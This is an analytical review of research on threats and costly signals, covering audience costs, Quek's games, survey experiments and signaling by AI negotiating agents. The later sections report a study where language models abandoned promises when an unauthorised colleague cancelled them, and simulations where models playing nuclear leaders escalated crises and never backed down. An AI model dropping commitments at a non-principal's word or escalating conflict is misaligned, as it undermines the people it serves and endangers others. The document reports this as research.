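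They also observed that where leaders did seem to fear punishment for backing down, the public was often already hawkish. Such a public might have punished a leader for giving way even if the leader had made no threat. Convincing evidence would therefore be a case in which the public opposed military action but still punished the leader for failing to carry out a threat.

In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs. The Cuban missile crisis is an especially awkward case for the theory because Fearon had used Kennedy's televised speech on Cuba as a motivating example. According to Trachtenberg, Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account. Snyder and Borghard also thought that Khrushchev behaved as if he did not understand the political damage Kennedy would suffer by backing down.

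In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical evidence that threats by democracies are more effective. Earlier studies had drawn that evidence from two large data sets on international disputes and crises. They showed that many of the cases did not include a threat at all. Success was also measured poorly, because a common test was whether the target had responded with military action, and a target can ignore a demand without taking any. Using a new data set designed to record threats and whether they worked, Downes and Sechser found that democracies did no better than other states.

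Supporters of the theory reply that selection biases the historians' evidence. If leaders avoid threats that they would be punished for abandoning, the record will contain few punishments even when leaders strongly fear them. And if opponents who take the penalty seriously tend to give way early, as Takei and colleagues suggest, the disputes that become famous crises will be those in which the opponent gave it little weight.

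Selection is a good answer to the argument that punishment is rare, but it does not make Cuba an example of the theory. If Khrushchev gave little thought to the penalty Kennedy would face for backing down, something else must explain why he gave way. Relying too heavily on selection is also risky, because a theory which predicts that the penalty will leave no trace is very hard to disprove with historical evidence. The experiments matter because some other kind of evidence has to show that the penalty exists.

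The experiments provide something close to the case Snyder and Borghard asked for. The most dovish respondents in the seven-country study preferred a leader who stayed out to one who threatened and used force, but they thought even less of a leader who threatened and then backed down. They seem to have opposed the war while still wanting the leader to keep a promise to fight it. But they were judging a fictional leader who made a clear threat, so their answers don't show what a dovish public would do after the vaguer threats leaders usually make.

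Downes and Sechser's results count strongly against the claim that democracies make better threats, but less against audience costs in general, because type of government is only a rough proxy for the size of the penalty for backing down. If Weeks is right, many of the autocracies in the comparison could tie their hands as well. American respondents in Takei and colleagues' experiment saw no difference between the two kinds of government, which also fits Downes and Sechser's results.

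The evidence supports the claim that people in many countries disapprove of a leader who makes a clear threat and abandons it without a good explanation. There is much less evidence that leaders deliberately use this disapproval to win disputes. Leaders may keep their threats vague because they fear disapproval or want to keep their options open, and in both cases they give up most of the threat's value as a signal.

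### A checklist for measuring the penalty

The same design works for any audience that might punish a broken threat, such as a union's members or a company's shareholders. A good study should cover the following points:

1. Choose the comparison to fit the question. To find out what an empty threat adds to the cost of conceding, compare a leader who threatens and backs down with one who concedes without a threat. To predict what the leader will do after making the threat, compare backing down with fighting, and include fights that end badly.

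2. Separate dislike of the threat from dislike of the broken word by testing all four combinations of words and actions. With about 370 people in each group, as in Levy and colleagues' survey, and answers as varied as those in the seven-country study, the standard error of the inconsistency penalty would be about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. This is precise enough to detect a penalty of 0.3 reliably.

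3. Find out whose disapproval matters. Record how hawkish respondents were before they read the story, and report the results separately for the people whose support the leader needs. Check as well that these people would learn that the leader had backed down, and that they could do something about it.

4. Give the leader an excuse. One group should read the excuse alone, and another should read it with a reply from a political rival. The penalty that remains is the one that an opponent should expect to bind the leader. Include a vague threat too, since that is what many real leaders would make.

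5. Ask the opponent's side to estimate the penalty, and compare the answers with the measured one. Begin with an open question about what the leader will do and why, so that the survey does not itself suggest that the leader's public matters.

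## Measuring whether receivers believe costly signals

Money spent on a threat, or a penalty for abandoning it, can prevent a fight only if the receiver draws the right conclusion, and the models assume that receivers do. Researchers have tested this assumption with three methods, which give different answers. Some ask people to rate imaginary threats, others have people respond to threats in games played for real money, and a few have looked at what governments did when they faced actual threats.

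### A game with a simple inference

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested sunk-cost signals with a game that makes the receiver's task as easy as possible. Quek had already described the experiments at length in a doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013). A sender and a receiver want the same prize, and the sender threatens to fight unless the receiver stays out. The sender can make this threat for free or pay 2 points that it will never get back. If the receiver confronts the sender, a resolved sender always fights and an unresolved one never does. Half the senders are resolved, and only the sender knows which kind it is. The payoffs in points are:

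| | Receiver stays out | Receiver confronts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved sender, free threat | sender 10, receiver 6 | sender 4, receiver 2 |
| Resolved sender, paid threat | sender 8, receiver 6 | sender 2, receiver 2 |
| Unresolved sender, free threat | sender 3, receiver 6 | sender 2, receiver 10 |
| Unresolved sender, paid threat | sender 1, receiver 6 | sender 0, receiver 10 |

An unresolved sender gets at most 1 point if it pays and at least 2 if it doesn't, so it should never pay. A receiver with no evidence about whether the sender is resolved expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points from confronting, the same as from staying out, so any real evidence should tip its decision. In the separating equilibrium, every resolved sender pays, and receivers stay out after a paid threat and confront after an unpaid one.

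Quek ran the game online with 339 American adults, who played once, and in a laboratory with 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who played three rounds with changing partners. The online figure excludes 36 people who failed more than one comprehension question about the rules.

| | Theory | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved senders who paid | 100% | 30% | 49% |
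| Unresolved senders who paid | 0% | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a paid threat | 100% | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 0% | 51% | 56% |

In both settings, resolved senders were far more likely to pay than unresolved ones, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Online, the difference in how receivers responded could easily be due to chance, and in the laboratory it is not statistically significant either. Quek calls this a sender-receiver gap, in which senders pay because they expect to be believed more, but receivers don't respond as the senders expect.

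### What the gap cost both sides

Paying was a mistake for resolved senders, given how receivers behaved. Online, a resolved sender that paid could expect 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.3 points, compared with 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 4 = 7.1 for one that didn't. In the laboratory, the figures were 6.3 and 7.4. A resolved sender gains 6 points when the receiver stays out instead of confronting it, so a signal that costs 2 points has to raise the chance that the receiver stays out by about 33 percentage points to break even.

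The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Only about 40 receivers in the online experiment saw a paid threat, and receivers in the laboratory made only 28 decisions after seeing one. If we pool the two experiments and treat every decision as independent, a paid threat made receivers about 9 percentage points more likely to stay out, with a margin of error of about 14 points. So receivers may have responded a little, but not by the third that would have made the signal worth sending.

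Senders also followed the logic less closely than the word "gap" suggests. Most resolved senders online kept their 2 points, and they had little reason to pay. Free threats already worked half the time, so even a sender certain that paying would convince the receiver could expect only 8 points instead of 7.1. About one in ten unresolved senders paid, although paying could never benefit them, so some of the resolved senders who paid were probably confused too.

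Receivers lost little money by ignoring the signal. Quek matched online receivers with 30 decisions recorded in an earlier run, in which 9 of 15 resolved senders and 3 of 15 unresolved senders had paid. A paid threat therefore came from a resolved sender 75 per cent of the time, and a free one 33 per cent of the time. A receiver who stayed out after a paid threat and confronted after a free one would have averaged 6.8 points, compared with 6 for one who ignored the signal. At 10 cents a point, with only one of three games counting towards the bonus, the difference was worth less than 3 cents. In the laboratory it was worth about 25 cents a round, and receivers there seemed to respond more to the signal.

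Quek suggests that the receiver has the harder job because it must work out what each type of sender would have done, while a sender knows its own type and only has to choose a message. Much larger rewards might encourage receivers to make the effort, though Quek notes that very high stakes have made people perform worse in some other experiments.

Another 117 online receivers weren't told what either type of sender stood to gain, so they couldn't work out who had a reason to pay. If anything, the signal influenced them more than it did the informed receivers, with 62 per cent staying out after a paid threat and 45 per cent after a free one. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups did not differ reliably. But the result suggests that people who respond to a sunk cost may be relying on a feeling that anyone who pays must be serious, which would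 mislead them when bluffers can afford to pay too.

### Rating threats at three levels of cost

The game had only one price. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek varied the size of the cost and tested all four kinds of cost component. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

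| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Change from 0 to 2 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | −0.43 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | −0.27 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +0.93 | +1.84 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a high cost raised the rating but a low cost did not. The rise for installment costs from 0 to 10 could be due to chance, although the rise from 2 to 10 was barely significant. With reducible costs, the rating rose at each step.

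The jump at high cost makes sense if respondents considered the other costs X could have chosen. They knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could infer from a cost of 2 that X had chosen a much smaller gesture than it could have. If only a cost close to 10 would deter a bluffer, a threat with a cost of 2 is no better evidence of resolve than a costless one. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal might do harm by revealing that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. Schelling quoted the military historian Alfred Vagts, who gave a similar warning about military demonstrations and cited Disraeli and Churchill in support.

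The ratings are weak evidence of such harm. All three fell when the cost rose from 0 to 2, but no single fall is significant. Judging from the p-values Quek reports, the falls average 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about 0.29. Logically, a sender who pays nothing should look at least as weak as one who pays a little. The small payment can look worse only if people see it as a deliberate choice to pay little but assume that a sender who made a free threat never considered paying.

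### Four versions of a free threat

At a cost of 0, all four experiments presented the same threat, which cost X nothing to make or break. Yet the average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. This 1.34-point spread is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four experiments. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the wording probably caused the spread.

The tied-hands version, unlike the sunk-cost version, stated that X "will pay a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat". Some respondents may have taken this to mean that the war itself would cost X nothing, which would make the threat easier to believe.

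Because of this, the final ratings are a poor guide to which kind of cost works best. At a cost of 10, tied hands scored 0.64 higher than sunk costs, but it had started 1.03 higher. Comparing the changes in ratings removes any effect of wording that is the same at every cost level. On this measure, reducible costs did much better than tied hands. The smaller differences among the other three kinds of cost could be due to chance, including the one between sunk and installment costs that Quek attributes to people discounting future payments.

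Even the changes in ratings are reliable only if the free threat is a sound baseline. The earlier calculation showed that tied-hands and fully reducible costs of the same size affect the sender's choice to fight equally, and their ratings were almost identical at a cost of 2 (4.18 and 4.04) and at a cost of 10 (4.91 and 4.95). The difference in their changes therefore comes from the ratings of the free threats. If the odd phrase raised all three tied-hands ratings equally, the advantage of reducible costs is real. Quek suggests that it arises because people will go to unusual lengths to recover a loss. But if people misread the phrase only when every cost was 0, the advantage comes from the wording.

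### Which costs receivers find easy to interpret

Quek's thesis includes a survey experiment with a more familiar signal. Respondents read that a country had mobilized its army during a territorial dispute, and Quek told some that this was "very costly" for the country and others that it was "not very costly". On the same scale from 0 to 6, the costly mobilization scored 5.00 and the less costly one 5.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores were so high that extra cost could not have raised them much. Perhaps respondents find an army on the border convincing regardless of what it costs to send.

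People might also have assumed that a country with an expensive mobilization faced an expensive war. Quek therefore told another 425 respondents about both costs. The average ratings were:

| | Mobilization very costly | Mobilization not very costly |
|---|---|---|
| War would be very costly | 4.72 | 4.51 |
| War would not be very costly | 5.37 | 5.48 |

The cost of mobilizing again made no clear difference, but people found the threat much more believable if the war would cost little. In a separate experiment, 210 people rated a public threat at 5.12 if backing down would be very costly and 4.20 if it would not. Excluding those who thought both outcomes equally likely, 93 per cent believed the threat in the first case and 74 per cent in the second.

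A receiver only has to consider what the sender will want to do later to see why a penalty for backing down matters. A sunk cost doesn't change that later decision, so the receiver must instead consider who would have been willing to pay it. This is harder, and people may often fail to do it. They don't always fail, though, since a sunk cost of 10 raised ratings in the 2017 experiments.

Quek also made tied-hands signals easier to interpret by telling respondents how costly backing down would be, which a real opponent would have to estimate.

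### Who is reading the signal

Most of these participants had never had to judge a real threat. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, gave a survey experiment to members of the Israeli Knesset as well as to the public. Both groups judged a country more resolved when it sent sunk-cost or tied-hands signals. This is good evidence that ordinary respondents can be a rough substitute for politicians, though the legislators were also judging a hypothetical crisis with nothing at stake.

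According to Quek, earlier studies of this kind didn't include a threat that explicitly cost nothing. Some of the increase that Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found may therefore come from the country having acted at all, whatever the cost. In the sunk-cost version of Quek's experiments, 54 per cent of people found even a free threat credible, close to the share of receivers who gave way to free threats in the games. People give cheap talk some credence, so a cost can add less to a threat's credibility.

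The legislators also disagreed with one another about how believable the signals were. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that these differences matched the legislators' general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. So a signal that convinces the average legislator may not convince the one who makes the decision.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how people's prior views affect how they interpret a signal meant to reassure them. They ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so the costly signals drove opinions further apart.

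Different starting points alone would not usually have this effect. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government is sincere and another thinks 60 per cent. If both believe that a sincere government is three times as likely as an insincere one to send the signal, Bayes' rule moves them to 43 and 82 per cent, and they remain about as far apart as before. But if the sceptic thinks an insincere government is just as likely to send it, the sceptic stays at 20 per cent and the gap grows from 40 points to 62, because the two disagree about how strongly the signal indicates sincerity. A sender facing a sceptic therefore has to show why a bluffer would not have sent the same signal, and spending more may not do that.

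Governments also tend to judge threats in groups. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. A costly signal sent late in a dispute may therefore have little influence on a committee that has already reached a judgment.

### How governments responded to real signals

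In real disputes the stakes are high enough to hold people's attention, but researchers can't assign the signals at random. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear power can protect a friend by announcing a commitment to defend it, or has to station nuclear weapons on the friend's territory. An announced alliance mainly ties hands, because the nuclear power's reputation suffers if it breaks its word, whereas stationing weapons brings the sunk and installment costs described earlier.

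They found that an alliance with a nuclear power prevented armed conflict better than the local presence of its weapons, which had little effect. In a summary that LSE (2014) published, they concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe is particularly weak.

This is surprising if receivers judge a commitment by how much the sender has spent on it. But the comparison has a selection problem. A nuclear power has most reason to station weapons where it thinks an attack is likely, which would make the weapons look less effective than they are. Countries that host such weapons also usually have the owner's promise of defence, so the finding may mean that the weapons add little to that promise. It is weaker evidence about whether the weapons would deter an attack without a promise.

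Post (2014), in *Strength in Signals*, used data on land, naval and air displays that states made in support of their threats. Targets were no more likely to comply when a display had higher sunk costs, but they were more likely to comply when some element of it tied the sender's hands. Land, naval and air displays were equally effective.

Post (2019) later took a different view of air power in *Flying to Fail*, arguing that mobilizing aircraft shows a lack of resolve. Compared with other displays, it costs less money, risks fewer lives, is politically easier to reverse, creates less danger of a clash, and does less to shift the balance of power. If this is right, a government that sends only aircraft may have the same problem as a sender that pays 2 when it could have paid 10.

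Neither of Post's studies can easily show whether a target complied because the display convinced it that the sender would fight or because the forces had made it more likely to lose. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser treat this as an open disagreement between two sets of theories. Compliance proves that a signal worked as a threat, without proving that the target learned anything about the sender's resolve.

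### Why ratings and choices can disagree

The games and the surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the games used a cost of 2, and a sunk cost of 2 didn't help in the survey either. However, players in the game could check from the payoffs that 2 points were enough to make bluffing pointless, whereas in the survey 2 was only a position near the bottom of a scale, and nobody knew what the territory was worth to X.

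Ratings and choices can also differ within one experiment. After making their decisions, the students in Quek's laboratory rated how likely the sender was to be resolved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Their ratings averaged 3.82 when the sender had paid to make the threat and 2.71 when the threat was free. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet payment had no clear effect on the students' decisions. The online players' average ratings were nearly the same for paid and free threats, at 3.05 and 3.01.

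A rating can record a small change in the receiver's belief, but a choice changes only if the belief crosses a threshold, which in this game is 50 per cent. A receiver whose estimate of the chance that the sender is resolved rises from 20 to 45 per cent has learned a lot but should still confront. One whose estimate rises from 55 to 90 per cent should stay out both before and after the change.

A receiver who dislikes risk might stay out even if the sender was probably bluffing, because staying out guaranteed 6 points, whereas confronting brought either 2 or 10. Online, players who were more willing to take risks confronted more often. Accounting for risk attitudes did not reveal an effect of the signal, but they help to explain why so many people gave way to free threats.

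Ratings have their own weaknesses. Someone who reads that a threat was "extremely costly" can guess which rating the researcher expects, and loses nothing by giving it. The students rated the sender after choosing, so some may have adjusted their rating to justify their choice.

Practice may make choices more sensible. Quek's players didn't learn the results of any round until the end. Quek cites two older economics experiments with many rounds. Ross Miller and Charles Plott set up markets in which sellers could add costly features to show that their goods were high quality. In the markets where signaling was relatively cheap, good and bad sellers had separated by the final periods. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden found that, in the last ten of twenty rounds, receivers responded better to a costly message than to silence. Because the comparison was with silence, it doesn't isolate the effect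 of the cost. Still, receivers may need to see some bluffs exposed before they learn how much to trust a costly signal.

### What a good test needs

In a better experiment, each receiver would state the chance that the sender is resolved and then choose whether to confront. Receivers would be paid for both, earning more the closer their stated chance is to the truth. The researcher could then tell whether a receiver misread the signal or understood it and chose caution. Stating a belief first could make people think harder about the choice, so half the receivers should choose first.

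Those beliefs should be judged against what the senders actually did. In Quek's online game, a perfectly informed receiver would have put the chance at 75 per cent after a paid threat and 33 per cent after a free one, not the 100 and 0 that the theory gives. Receivers who know that some senders make mistakes are right to be less than certain.

The experiment should vary the cost of the signal, and the payoffs should make clear what each level reveals about the sender. In Quek's game, any price above 1 point and below 6 can separate the two types, because an unresolved sender can't profit from paying it and a resolved one can if doing so convinces the receiver. A test could compare prices of 0.5, 2 and 5. If receivers reason about who would pay, they should treat 2 and 5 alike and be more sceptical of 0.5. If they are just impressed by large payments, their belief will rise steadily with the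 price. Every version of the experiment should word the free threat identically, and a separate group should receive no threat.

A study also needs about 160 independent decisions after each kind of threat to reliably detect an increase from 55 to 70 per cent in the share of receivers who stay out. That is nearly four times as many as Quek had after paid threats online. Receivers who ignore the signal should stand to lose more than a few cents.

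Finally, the receivers should play long enough to learn from the outcomes, and then face senders who can afford the same payment even when they are bluffing, so that it no longer separates the types. A receiver that understands the signal will stop trusting it, while one that has only learned to associate payment with resolve will keep giving way. This check is just as useful if the receiver is an artificial agent.

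## Choosing a cost that an artificial agent can bear

A cost that would bind a human sender may have no effect on an artificial one. A head of government who backs down may lose office, and a club that forfeits its bond has less money to spend. An artificial agent that negotiates for someone else has no office or savings of its own, so a loss affects its choices only if someone has arranged for it to. The agent may also be one of many identical copies, and the people it works for can rewrite its instructions during a dispute.

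### Four questions about any cost

The person or organization that an agent acts for is its principal. Before relying on a cost, a receiver should ask:

1. Does it count in what the agent or its principal pursues?
2. Does it weigh more on a bluffer than on a resolved sender?
3. Can the receiver verify it?
4. Can the sender undo it?

The cost must fall on the principal if the principal decides whether to fight, but it must affect the agent's choice if the agent decides. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser whose payoff depends only on its conversation with its user, and assumes that money cannot motivate it. A fine imposed a month later would not affect such an agent's choice.

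That is an assumption of their model, and an agent instructed to maximize its principal's profit can take a fine into account. But the exact instructions matter. An agent that has a budget of $5,000 to win a prize and gets no credit for money left over will pay a $2,400 fee however little its principal wants the prize.

Applied to the main devices, the four questions give these answers:

| Device | Does it count? | Heavier for a bluffer? | Can the receiver verify it? | Can the sender undo it? |
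|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned money | If the payer has other uses for it | Only if a resolved sender gains more from being believed | Yes, with a receipt | By a secret refund |
| Burned computation | If the machines were not idle | Often not | Yes | No |
| Forfeitable bond | If the payer has other uses for it | Yes | Yes, if the holder is independent | By a refund or a sham fight |
| Contractual penalty | If the decider expects to pay | Yes | The terms, but not the enforcement | By delay or insolvency |
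| Reputation | If the identity has future business | Yes | If the record is public | By taking a new identity |
| Fixed program | It removes the choice | Yes | With difficulty | By overriding it |

### Why effort has lost its value

The table leaves out effort because making an effort no longer requires giving up much. A careful letter once took hours that the writer could have spent on something else, but an AI system can write one in seconds.

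Immorlica and colleagues show the effect with a professor who writes a letter about a student to an employer. The student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. The effort of writing a strong letter reduces the professor's payoff by 4, while a weak letter takes no effort. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

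In the equilibrium where letters matter, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones, and the employer hires two thirds of the students who have them. A strong letter for a typical student is worth writing whenever 6 times the chance of a job exceeds the letter's cost. If AI cuts that cost from 4 to 1, the employer's hiring rate has to fall to one in six to keep the professor from writing strong letters for every typical student. The professor's average payoff then drops from 4/3 to 1/3, even though each letter costs less.

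A higher cost would help. If a strong letter cost slightly more than 6, no professor would write one for a typical student. The employer could then hire everyone with a strong letter, and the professor's average payoff would be almost 2. The professor would like to promise not to use AI, but the model gives the professor no way to make that promise binding.

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, found a similar loss in practice. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job description. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker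 would finish the job. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the website's launch of its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so the correlation also fell for letters written without it, and workers who still made the effort lost much of the benefit.

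Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which removes the signal completely, whereas applicants used the tool to help write only 17 per cent of the letters in the data.

Effort can keep some value as a signal when the receiver knows who made it. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learn that applicants are using AI put more value on good letters written by people. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that AI can make a signal more or less informative, depending on who benefits most from using it. Neither point helps an artificial agent much in a dispute, because it can write a long, well-argued threat with almost no effort, whether or not it is bluffing.

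### Burning money or computation

Money that the sender cannot recover is the simplest replacement for effort. The receiver needs a receipt that names the dispute, or ten copies of the same agent could show one receipt to ten rivals. The receiver also needs to know who got the money, because a company loses nothing if its agent pays a fee to a platform that the company owns.

Burned computation is easier to check without a trusted third party. The sender solves a pointless puzzle that needs a known amount of processing, and anyone can confirm the answer quickly. But what the sender gives up depends on how busy its machines are. Running the puzzle on idle machines uses little more than electricity, while a sender whose machines are all busy has to put off real work. In a dispute over computing time, the sender with spare capacity can therefore burn the most, even though it may need the time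 least.

### Bonds and contractual penalties

A forfeitable bond suits an artificial agent because the sender hands over the money before the dispute begins. If the agent then backs down, its principal can't get the money back by editing the agent's instructions or restarting it under another name.

A smart contract can hold the bond. It is a program, run by many computers on a shared ledger, that pays out according to rules nobody can change alone. This removes the risk that the holder will favour the sender, but the payout still depends on whether the sender backed down. If the sender backs down outside the ledger, somebody has to report it, and the sender can bribe that person.

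If the rules return the bond to any sender that goes to a hearing, a bluffer could also recover its bond, even if it turned up without evidence and lost. If a token appearance costs $200, the bluffer loses only that amount instead of its $1,500 bond. The rules therefore have to define what counts as seriously contesting a case, for example by requiring the sender to pay its full share of the hearing's costs in advance.

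It is better for a forfeited bond to go to an outsider with no interest in the dispute than to the rival. The rival could offer to return the money in exchange for an immediate surrender, which would remove the penalty.

A contractual penalty works like a bond that the sender hasn't paid yet. It ties up no money, but someone has to collect it, and the agent usually owns nothing. The contract must therefore bind the principal, but even then the principal can delay payment or act through a company with no assets.

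If the agent makes the decision, its developer could build in a penalty for backing down. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes emails and has a built-in penalty against humour. A user who only slightly prefers a funny email can still get one by claiming to want it very much. Similarly, a principal could offset a penalty for conceding by telling the agent that a fight would be a catastrophe. So the receiver would have to see the agent's instructions as well as the penalty.

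### Reputations that can be replaced

An agent that deals with the same parties repeatedly can put its reputation at risk. The penalty is the value of the business it would lose, up to the cost of replacing its identity. If the principal can register a new agent for $50 and would lose only $200 of trade while that agent becomes established, losing the old agent's reputation costs the principal at most $250, no matter how long its record is.

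Making new identities expensive fixes this but shuts out newcomers. When letters on Freelancer.com lost their value, the correlation between workers' reputation scores and employers' replies rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues warn that such a shift favours established workers. The shift may not have helped employers much, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Newcomers can post a bond without having a record, so a platform that accepts bonds is easier to enter.

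An artificial agent's record may also be a poor guide to its future behavior, because the principal may have changed its model and instructions since. Attaching the reputation to the principal solves several of these problems. The principal's reputation then suffers if any copy breaks a commitment, and the principal can't avoid this by retiring that copy.

### Handing the decision to a fixed program

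The sender can avoid the question of whether a penalty matters to it by giving the decision to a program that cannot concede. This commits the sender the way burning a bridge commits an army, but the receiver needs proof that the program controls the decision.

An instruction to a language model is much weaker than such a program. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in scripted office chats where the assistant promised a colleague that it would do a task and was later told not to. When a colleague with no authority over the promise cancelled it directly, two of the larger models dropped the task in 83 and 89 per cent of runs. A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel largely prevented this in those two models. Smaller models often did the task even after the right person had cancelled it. The policy didn't stop that, but keeping their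 own record of open commitments did for four of the five models that used one.

These were small favours with nothing at stake, but they show that someone other than the principal may be able to undo an agent's commitment. A threat also needs a stricter rule than a promise. The person owed a promise can properly release the agent from it, but a rival would gladly release the sender from a threat, so neither side can have the power to cancel a threat.

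Showing the receiver the program's source code does not prove that the sender is running it. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which runs a program that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can issue a certificate, known as an attestation, that identifies the program. Even so, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. The certificate also doesn't show whether the principal can switch off the machine or settle the dispute by other means.

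*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight error. If the rival is certain that the sender has installed the program, it will dismiss any sign to the contrary as a faulty observation and still give way. The sender then doesn't need to install the program, so the rival has no good reason to be certain. The problem is less severe when the rival is unsure what kind of sender it faces, because it has a reason to take imperfect evidence seriously.

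### Whether people believe automated threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether removing human control makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants in Britain read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They all saw a vague warning first, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch; in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

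The first experiment had 800 participants. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Automation raised the average estimate of that probability by a further 12 percentage points. It also made people less willing to defy the threat. Twenty per cent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control.

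The automated version in that experiment stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out this statement. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment put both explicit threats to 117 members of the British Parliament. Their average estimates were:

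| | Vague warning | Putin decides | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance that Russia would use one by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made no significant difference to either estimate, but the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

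The evidence for automation is therefore weakest among the people closest to the real decision. It also comes from a story in which intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system existed and was on. A real opponent would have to find this out.

Even a modest gain in credibility is dangerous, because it gives governments a reason to automate their threats. An automatic system carries out the threat when its sensors report an attack, whether or not there has been one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on. If a system were built to be impossible to override, nobody could stop it from acting on a false alarm. Members of the public in the first experiment put the chance of accidental use 13 points higher when the threat was automated.

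Credible threats also bring peace only if one side gives way. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. No model chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent. This is weak evidence about how deployed agents would behave, because the models were playing roles in a game, but it is a reason not to assume that two agents will settle if they believe each other's threats.

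### Proving the facts instead of paying

A sender that can prove its claim doesn't need a costly signal. In the $100 example, only B knows whether a fight would cost it $20 or $5. If the cost is $5 and B can prove it by opening its accounts, A will demand $55 instead of $70. If B refuses to open them, A will infer that the cost is $20. Economists call this process unraveling. Each party with favorable evidence has a reason to disclose it, until staying silent implies that a party has none.

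Unraveling can fail when the proof also reveals information that the rival could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could prevent a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the rival would launch a sneak attack only if it knew this. So a strong country may refuse the inspection, and the war goes ahead.

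When B has the $5 cost, it gets $45 whether it accepts A's demand of $55 or fights, so it gains nothing by opening its accounts. Any harm from opening them, however small, is enough to keep it silent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that can examine the other side's device before revealing anything. The device discloses its side's information only if the other device will disclose in return and carry out an agreed action. Otherwise it keeps the information private and punishes the other side. In the example, A's program could commit A to demanding only $50 and making no other use of the accounts. If B has the $5 cost, B would get $50 instead of $45, and A would get $50 instead of the $30 it expects from a fight.

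Such devices can provably support any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under punishment, including every efficient one, such as a settlement without a fight. The programs avoid waiting for each other forever because each has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, and a shared random signal makes them do so together.

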